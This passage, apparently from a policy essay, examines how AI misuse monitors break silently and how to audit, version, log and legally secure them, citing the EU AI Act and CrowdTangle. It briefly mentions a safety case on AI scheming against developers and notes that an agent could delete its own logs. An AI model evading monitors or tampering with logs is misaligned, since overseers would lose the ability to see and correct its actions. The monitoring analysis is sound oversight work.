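Reliability engineers have a similar problem with safety equipment that operates only in an emergency, because a fault can stay hidden until someone tests the equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* describes the average chance that such equipment fails when needed as its "mean fractional downtime" between tests. The same calculation gives the share of time that a company's monitor is broken.

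Suppose breaking changes arrive at random, $\lambda$ times a year on average, and the company finds them only at audits every $T$ years. The chance that at least one has arrived by time $t$ after an audit is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging this over the interval gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt = 1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}.$$

| Breaking changes per year | Yearly audits | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly |
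|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 6% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 57% | 21% | 8% | 2% |
| 6 | 83% | 48% | 21% | 6% |

When $\lambda T$ is small, the result is close to $\lambda T/2$, because a fault on average starts halfway through the interval. Halving the interval then halves the time the monitor is broken.

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady rate, and that a break lasts until the next audit. If a vendor releases changes on one day each quarter, a company that audits the day after will do much better than the table shows. "Broken" also needs a definition, since a fault might affect only one route or one rule.

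The most doubtful assumption is that every audit finds every fault. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* separates the faults that a test can reveal from those it can't, which may stay hidden for the system's whole life. Suppose a company's audits always miss a tenth of breaking changes, perhaps because they never test one of its cloud services. With two breaking changes a year, the chance that a hidden fault is present after three years is 45 percent. Over those three years, the monitor would be broken about 30 percent of the time even with monthly audits, compared with 8 percent if the audits found everything.

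To estimate $\lambda$, a company can find the entries in the provider's changelog that affect a field, event or default setting its rules need, then count how many would have broken a rule. If it finds three in 18 months, the estimate is two a year. But three events are consistent with a true rate from about 0.4 to 5.8 a year, so quarterly audits could leave the monitor broken 5 to 47 percent of the time.

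A changelog also omits unannounced changes. Chauvin and colleagues' first study of live models found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, though not all of them would break a monitor. The company's own audits give a better estimate once it has enough of them. If four of ten quarterly audits find a break, then $1-e^{-\lambda/4}=0.4$, and $\lambda$ is again about two. This estimate includes unannounced changes but still omits faults that the audits can't find.

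Testing announced changes in addition to running scheduled audits can achieve more than auditing more often. If the provider announces three-quarters of its breaking changes and the company tests each one on the day it arrives, the scheduled audits have only 0.5 breaking changes a year left to find. Quarterly audits would then leave the monitor broken 6 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for monthly audits alone. The company would also have to test announced changes that turn out to be harmless, but it could limit those tests to the rules that use the affected data.

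### Practice in banking, medicine and safety cases

In the United States, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases the timing and frequency of validation on a model's purpose, how often it changes and what data the bank has, and sets no fixed interval. The Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors issued it to replace guidance that had applied since 2011. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need prevents this, the supervisors recommend telling users about the model's limitations and considering closer monitoring or limits on its use. They apply the same principles to vendors' products, even when the bank can't inspect the code or data.

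The guidance offers less support for AI monitors than it may appear to. The law firm Davis Polk quotes the agencies' aim "to reduce unnecessary burden", and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance. The guidance also excludes simple deterministic rules and generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a bank's search for strange shell commands or a language model that scores sessions. The agencies still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for such tools.

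The best-known case in medicine is sepsis-alert software made by the company Epic, which the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that Covid had changed the hospital's patients, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

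Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts at Michigan and three other health systems three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first Covid case. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Part of the increase came about because planned operations were cancelled, which left sicker patients in the hospitals. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to only 14 percent.

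Michigan acted three to four weeks after its first Covid patient, because nurses complained about the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so their figures can't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. The figures do show how quickly a monitor's workload can change when the population it monitors changes.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend dividing the job of noticing such changes. A hospital's AI committee should learn of every change to record software or diagnosis codes that could affect a model, and doctors and nurses should report changes that the IT department may miss. A company could likewise divide the work between the engineers who update its agents and the analysts who read the alerts.

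*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends keeping an AI judge's model on a fixed version and repeating the full validation before releasing any update. It also suggests a formal review if, for example, people override more than 15 percent of the judge's decisions. That limit would probably have caught a flood of false alarms like Michigan's. It would be a poor guide to missed misuse, because analysts can only override alerts they receive.

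Developers of safety-critical systems write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls a safety case a "through-life document", which developers maintain until they retire the system. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models were not yet capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case list the conditions for reassessing it, including model updates, jumps in capability, changes in how people use the system, and new information about threats.

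A safety case that relies on a monitor could add "command text is missing on any route" to that list. Writing the conditions down beforehand makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an inconvenient result.

### What a re-audit should contain

A full re-audit of a misuse monitor would include these steps:

1. Compare the last validation claim with the current rules, software versions and routes.
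2. Count the records on each route, and the fields the rules need, against an independent list of devices or sessions.
3. Send planted events through every route.
4. Run a fixed set of labelled sessions through the monitor and compare the results with last time.
5. Have people label a new random sample of sessions, including ones that the monitor didn't flag.
6. Write a new validation claim, with the date and the changes that would end it.

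Leest and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the conditions a model was built for still hold, from validation, which checks whether the model achieves its purpose. Comparing versions and counting records are verification, and a program can do much of this every day. Human labelling is more expensive, so a company might do it only at scheduled audits and after major changes.

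The fixed set shows whether the monitor itself has changed. Pinterest checks its labeller the same way, by relabelling stored posts. The new sample can reveal errors on kinds of session that didn't exist when the company put the fixed set together.

For monitors that use a language model, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show why a single average isn't enough. They had old and new versions of three AI judges score the same research proposals:

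| Replacement | Main change in the scores | Share of the top 30% that changed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by about a third of a standard deviation | 37% | Adjust the scores |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Harsher on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | 39% | Rescore with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Same score for 93% of proposals | 59% | Don't use the new judge |

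A company can lower its threshold if a new model simply scores every session lower, but no threshold will recover the old results if the model puts sessions in a different order. A third kind of failure, in which the model gives nearly everything the same score, could escape a reviewer who reads only the explanations. The new Mistral judge did this while still writing specific reasons for each proposal. These failures can also overlap. Even with Qwen, the top group changed by 12 percentage points more between versions than when the same version scored the proposals twice.

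Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judges, using 48 fixed proposals, to identify the kind of failure before anyone relies on the new model. They set its thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried it on two further replacements. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the audit correctly recommended adjusting the scores. The two versions placed 12.5 percent of the fixed proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33 percent of a larger pool. A small fixed set can thus identify the problem but understate how many decisions it affects.

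In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade student essays. On the 977 essays scored from 0 to 1,000, average scores shifted by 19 to 133 points in all five comparisons between older and newer model versions. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, but detecting the smallest took about 100. A company should decide how small a change would matter before choosing the size of its fixed set.

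### Correcting past results

When an audit finds a fault, the company also has to decide what to do about results it has already reported. It should first work out when the fault began, using version numbers and stored records. If it can't, every result since the last audit that found no fault is in doubt.

The company should restate the figures if it can recalculate them. The Wikimedia Foundation could restate its page views because it had kept detailed logs longer than usual. If the fault was in a rule or a scoring model, the company can run the corrected version on its stored sessions. If records are missing, it needs to estimate how many.

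Suppose the company confirmed 72 cases in March and 48 in April, and an audit then finds that a collector dropped a third of all records throughout April. If misuse sessions lost records at the same rate, the corrected April figure is also 72. If the company knows only that misuse sessions lost between 20 and 60 percent of their records, the corrected figure could be from 60 to 120. The company should then mark the April count as incomplete, publish that range, and stop describing April as an improvement.

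If the company can't put any limit on the error, it should withdraw the figure. In every case it should keep the old number beside the correction, with the date and the reason. NCMEC's revised page on AI-related reports has no such note.

Decisions about individuals need correcting too. If a new model doubled the false positive rate, someone should review the decision to remove access from any employee or customer because of its flags. If records were missing, an investigator may need to reopen a case that was closed for lack of evidence in the logs.

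### Whether to suspend the monitor

Michigan had good reason to pause its sepsis alerts, since each false alert took up nurses' time during an emergency. But in the earlier example, a misuse monitor that had lost half its recall would still find 36 of 100 misuse sessions, and switching it off would mean missing those too.

The company can usually keep the monitor running but stop reporting the monthly count as a trend and stop treating a lack of alerts as evidence of safety. If the fault produces false flags, people should review each one before the company blocks an account. Keeping the monitor running makes little sense if its judge gives nearly every session the same score, because its flags then contain almost no information. In that case, the company could return to the previous version while it looks for a replacement, if the provider still offers that version. Sunkavalli lost access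 to one model partway through the study.

### The costs of auditing too often

A program can rescore fixed cases cheaply. Sunkavalli's whole study used more than 110,000 language model calls and cost about $460. Human labels cost far more, and a small sample may be inconclusive. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) simulated a cautious test for deciding whether an AI agent should keep a change it has made to itself. With an unbiased evaluator, and 5,000 evaluation cases and 5,000 calibration cases per measure, the test approved only 53 percent of real improvements. With 20,000 of each, it approved all of them.

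Updating the documentation also takes work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles to keeping a safety case continuously up to date, including too much evidence and a lack of common standards for tracking it.

More audits also produce more false alarms. If each one has a 5 percent chance of declaring a working monitor broken, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 19 percent with quarterly audits, 46 percent with monthly ones and 93 percent with weekly ones. The company can reduce false alarms by repeating a failed test before changing anything.

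A test can itself do damage. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on testing safety equipment lists harms including taking the equipment out of service, introducing new defects and restoring it incorrectly. An engineer testing an AI monitor might exclude a test account from alerts and forget to remove the exclusion, which would let a thief later use the account unnoticed.

If each audit takes the monitor out of action for a fraction $a$ of a year, the total time without a working monitor is roughly $\lambda T/2 + a/T$. This is smallest when

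$$T = \sqrt{2a/\lambda}.$$

If there are two breaking changes a year and each audit loses one day, the best interval between audits is about 19 days. Weekly audits would leave the company without a working monitor about 16 percent of the time, and monthly audits about 11 percent. Running the audit alongside the live monitor avoids most of this loss.

The most serious objection is that companies may change their monitors after an audit. If a team adjusts its monitor every month, each month's count of confirmed cases comes from a slightly different monitor. Suppose the team accepts any new version whose recall is no more than one percentage point below the previous one's. After 12 such changes, recall could fall from 80 to 68 percent even though every version passed. Confirmed cases would then drop by 15 percent with no change in misuse.

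Lonkar proves more generally that the possible loss since the original version is the sum of the losses allowed at each replacement. Lonkar therefore recommends running a "bridge test" that compares each new reference version with the old one on the same measure, and keeping a running total of the allowed losses.

A company can still audit its monitor just as often, because an audit doesn't have to lead to an adjustment. It could check the monitor every month but change the version behind its published trend only once a year, running the old and new versions on the same sessions for a few weeks at each change. It could use a separate version to catch individual cases and improve that one as often as it likes.

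## Notice from providers, or data of one's own

Audits detect a monitor's failure only after it happens. Companies would learn of some failures sooner if providers were required to announce changes that affect monitoring. Companies could also depend less on providers by recording their staff's AI sessions themselves.

### The argument for a duty of notice

The case for such a duty has four premises:

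1. Companies and researchers rely on a provider's records to detect misuse, and a change to those records can make their monitors wrong without causing an error.
2. Only the provider knows of the change before it takes effect.
3. The provider can tell them cheaply.
4. Anyone who can cheaply warn people of a problem they are about to cause them, when nobody else can, should do so.

It follows that providers should announce changes that affect monitoring. Few people would reject the moral principle in the last premise, so the dispute is mostly about the other three.

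A provider may not know who relies on its data (Sculley and colleagues call such users "undeclared consumers"), but it can still publish a notice. Not knowing its users does limit what a duty to give notice can cover. Anthropic documents its telemetry as a way to monitor agents, so it can expect customers to build rules on the fields it describes. No AI company promised how often its models would write "delve", so it would be unreasonable to expect a warning before that frequency changed. Google's flu estimates are a harder case, because Google ran both the search engine and the model. Even so, an engineer who added search suggestions in 2011 could hardly have predicted their effect on flu searches. A workable duty would therefore cover documented records, but not the many ways a product can affect what people do.

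The provider is nearly always the only one who knows about a planned change, but it may not know about an accident at first. Microsoft took about three days to notice that its logs were failing in September 2024, and outsiders found the gaps in Copilot's records before Microsoft acknowledged them. Providers can't give advance notice of faults they don't know about, so a duty to give notice only of planned changes would miss some of the worst cases.

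Writing a notice takes little time. Finding out whether a release affects the logs takes longer, but a program can compare test records from before and after. A notice about Copilot from Microsoft (2025) already has a standard form that includes a question about whether the change will "modify, interrupt, or disable" audit logging.

The larger burden may fall on the customers who read the notices. Suppose a customer gets 300 notices a year and spends ten minutes on each, or 50 hours. If two changes a year break its monitor, and each would take 20 hours to diagnose without a notice, reading every notice takes more time than it saves. This comparison leaves out the misuse that the monitor misses while it is broken. If the provider labels the 12 notices about changes that affect logs, the customer can read only those, which takes two hours.

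Labels would also help address the complaint that notices go unread. Notices are easy to miss: in 2024 many security teams lacked permission to open Microsoft's notice about its lost logs, and Microsoft lists news about Copilot Chat separately from news about the paid Copilot. But according to Microsoft (2026), customers have been able to connect their own AI tools to its release information since April 2026. A company that has listed the fields each of its rules needs could have a program check each notice against that list.

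A notice that nobody read at the time can still help an analyst date a jump in the figures a year later, but only if the provider preserves the original wording. Microsoft's Message Center shows only the current version of each notice. When Microsoft revised its October 2025 notice about Copilot, it wrote "We have updated the content" without saying what had changed. A separate archive has begun to keep the older versions.

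Some details could help abusers. If a provider announces that browser sessions will no longer include command text, a dishonest employee learns where to work unobserved. This is a good reason to give the details of an open gap only to customers' security teams and to keep detection thresholds secret, but it doesn't justify silence once the gap is closed. Microsoft was about to repair Copilot's incomplete audit records when it decided not to notify customers about them. A notice after the repair would have given abusers nothing to exploit.

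### Notice, disclosure, version numbers and stability

A provider could make several different promises to its customers, and they protect against different faults.

Advance notice gives a customer time to rewrite a rule or to measure its monitor before and after the change. Microsoft's October 2025 notice came a few weeks before Copilot's logs began to include more of what administrators do to AI agents. The logs would start to record blocking, deploying and removing an agent in October, and publishing or deleting one in November. A team that counted administrators' actions could therefore expect the count to jump twice, even if the administrators behaved as before. Since 2026, Microsoft has also let customers delay eligible major features by 30 days, starting with Microsoft 365 Copilot.

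A notice about a product change can leave it unclear how the change affects the logs. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024) identified, in news about Copilot features, that Copilot's audit records now listed the resources it had used to answer a question, in a field that had previously been empty. An analyst counting sensitive files in that field would have seen the number rise from zero, and might not have thought to look for the reason in an announcement about meetings.

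Of these promises, only disclosure after a fault helps with accidents. To be useful, the disclosure has to say when the gap began and ended, which products it affected, and whether anyone can recover the records. A customer needs those facts to correct a published count or reopen an investigation.

Version numbers help even if nobody reads the notices. Suppose an update removes command text from an agent's records and reaches 50 of a company's 1,000 laptops each week. After six weeks, 300 laptops have the update and 700 don't. If every record includes the software version, the team can compare the two groups in the same week. A much lower rate of flags on the updated laptops would suggest that the update is the cause, since a general change in staff behavior should affect both groups. The comparison is weaker if one department gets its updates first. It fails if the provider changes the records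 without changing the version number, as can happen with hosted models, and records that never arrive have no version number to compare.

Guaranteed stability requires the most from a provider, which has to keep the old format working until an agreed date. Ideally, it would send both formats for a while so that customers could run the old and new rules on the same sessions, but OpenTelemetry's opt-in setting offers one format or the other. A provider can have good reasons to refuse a long guarantee. If its logs turn out to expose medical details, it shouldn't keep sending those details for another year because a customer's rule depends on them.

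### Recording the sessions oneself

Elastic's gateway receives records that Anthropic's software writes. A company can go further by sending its agents' requests to the model through its own gateway and keeping a copy of each request and answer. An agent that runs a command on a laptop usually sends the result to the model in its next request, so the gateway can capture the command and much of what the command did.

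The main advantage is that the company has the original text. If the provider renames a field in the model's answers, the company's rule may stop matching, but an engineer can correct the rule and run it again on the stored sessions.

A gateway still leaves large gaps:

| Activity | What the company's gateway captures | What the vendor may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Request from an agent set up to use the gateway | Full text | Full text, depending on retention |
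| Command on a laptop | The command, and any output sent back to the model | The same |
| Code the vendor runs on its own servers | Only what the vendor returns | A fuller record |
| Scheduled agent that runs entirely in the vendor's cloud | Nothing | A record of the session |
| Personal account on a private phone | Nothing | A record that the employer can't see |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. A company can block direct connections to AI services from its own laptops, but it can't do the same on an employee's phone. Strict monitoring may lead employees to use their phones instead.

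Companies that build their own AI systems can decide what to log from the start. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* recommends recording inputs, outputs, times and any changes users make, and defining who may read the logs. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* also considers whether logs can survive tampering. Tampering is a particular concern with agents, because an agent that can delete files on a laptop may be able to delete a log stored there.

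Storage is affordable if the company avoids saving the same text repeatedly. Suppose its agents run a million sessions a month, each with 50 requests, and resend the whole conversation with every request. If each conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, copying every request takes about 10 megabytes a session, or 10 terabytes a month. Storing each piece of text only once takes 0.4 terabytes a month. The staff who run the gateway probably cost more than the disks. They also have to decide whether a gateway failure stops everyone's agents or leaves the sessions unrecorded.

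Privacy is a more serious problem. The gateway would collect passwords, clients' documents and staff's health questions to chatbots in one place, making it a target for theft. The company could keep the text for 30 days and only times and costs after that, but then it could rerun a corrected rule on only the last month's text. It could let analysts open only flagged sessions, but then nobody could review the random sample needed to estimate recall. A reasonable compromise is to let a few named reviewers open a small random sample and log each access.

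### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review. An agent that writes code or tidies folders would probably not be subject to these duties. A monitor that uses AI to judge employees' behaviour might count as high-risk.

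Under the Act, whoever develops such a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events relevant to a deployer's own monitoring. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep these logs for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers, with the same limit.

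Because of that limit, Article 26 does little for deployers whose logs stay on a vendor's servers. If they can't reach the logs, they have no duty to keep them, and the article gives them no right to a copy. Even firms that control their logs may struggle to show they have kept them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* includes proof of monitoring and log retention among the evidence gaps it covers.

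None of the articles on record-keeping, instructions, log retention and deployers' duties requires a provider to announce a later change to its logs. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which covers the instructions that come with a system, comes closest. The instructions must list any changes the provider had already planned when the system was first assessed and explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. They must also be correct, so a provider that changed its logs would presumably have to revise them, but Article 13 doesn't require it to tell anyone about the revision. Article 26, however, requires deployers to inform the provider when they find a serious risk.

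Under Article 20, a provider that believes its system breaks the Act's rules must correct it and, where applicable, inform deployers. A logging failure bad enough to breach Article 12 would seem to trigger this duty, but a renamed field probably wouldn't.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording on logs. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

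The same amendment may do more for monitoring through its rules on suppliers. If a firm builds hiring software on another company's AI model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the Act. The amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article doesn't mention notice of changes to logs, but the firm could argue that it can't meet its own logging duties without such notice. A draft European standard on AI logging, EN 18229-1, could also help settle what deployers should receive. VDE, a German engineering association, lists events for deployers' monitoring among the subjects the draft covers.

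US bank supervisors' 2026 guidance on models does not require vendors to give notice to the banks that buy their products. Any company can try to get notice by contract instead. A useful clause would name the log fields the customer depends on, set a notice period for changing them, and require the vendor to disclose gaps and their dates. A large bank has some chance of getting such a clause, but a small firm will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

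### What researchers lost with CrowdTangle

Outside researchers can't put a gateway in front of a social network, and most have no contract to negotiate. Many of those who studied Facebook and Instagram relied on CrowdTangle, a free tool from Meta, which owns both platforms. It counted likes, comments, shares and other reactions on public posts, and researchers and journalists used it to track how false stories spread. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, despite protests reported by Ortutay (2024).

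Meta gave ample notice that it would close CrowdTangle. Scire (2024) reported researchers' reactions in March, five months before the closure. Meta told users it wanted to concentrate on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed partly to meet new legal requirements. The Mozilla Foundation and several dozen other groups and researchers asked Meta to keep CrowdTangle running until January, as The Independent reported, but Meta closed it on schedule.

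The replacement admitted fewer people, because applicants had to come from an academic institution or a nonprofit with research as a main purpose. This excluded commercial newsrooms. OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024) reports that hundreds of researchers thought the library "isn't yet sufficient". Iyer's *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (2024) adds that the library lacked many of CrowdTangle's features and that Meta had explained the transition poorly.

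Even a researcher who gained access would have had to start a new series with care. At the time of the closure, the library covered Facebook pages, groups and events, but personal profiles only if they were verified or had at least 25,000 followers (The Washington Times, 2024). An unverified profile that grew from 24,000 to 26,000 followers would therefore enter the data, and a count of misleading posts could rise even if people posted no more of them.

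The five months' notice was most useful to people who could use both tools before August. They could count the same posts in each and work out how the figures differed. A newsroom that didn't qualify for the library learned only when its data would end.

### The Digital Services Act

European law now gives researchers a right to some of this data. Since 2023, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms and search engines to give eligible researchers data that is already public on their sites, in real time where technically possible. Since October 2025, researchers who meet stricter conditions have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that isn't public. In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights.

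In December 2025 the European Commission enforced the rule on public data against X, formerly Twitter. It fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe the Commission's findings in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. For five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 percent of them. The access it gave was equivalent to a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. Marsh and Seiling both work for projects that campaign for or coordinate access to platform data, but these details come from the Commission's decision.

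The decision also protects scraping, in which researchers collect their own data by using a program to copy what a website shows. X's terms banned scraping, and the Commission found that applying such a ban to eligible researchers contradicts Article 40. Researchers who scrape don't depend on what the platform chooses to export, but the platform still controls the site. X can redesign a page so that the program fails, or block the program until the researcher proves that they qualify.

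X has until about January 2027 to carry out a plan that includes free access and an end to the scraping ban for eligible researchers. According to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accepted the plan even though the board of national regulators had judged the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient.

Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle has faced scrutiny under the same law. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that neither company gave researchers adequate access to public data. Their procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). In November 2026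 the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding, but its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, covers users' reports and appeals and does not mention researchers.

The right to public data would help track AI misuse mainly in public posts, such as fake images that spread on a social network. It doesn't cover private conversations with a chatbot. The provision for non-public data might cover them if the chatbot were part of a platform or search engine large enough to fall under the law. As Marsh and Seiling describe them, neither provision requires a platform to announce a change in what its data contain.
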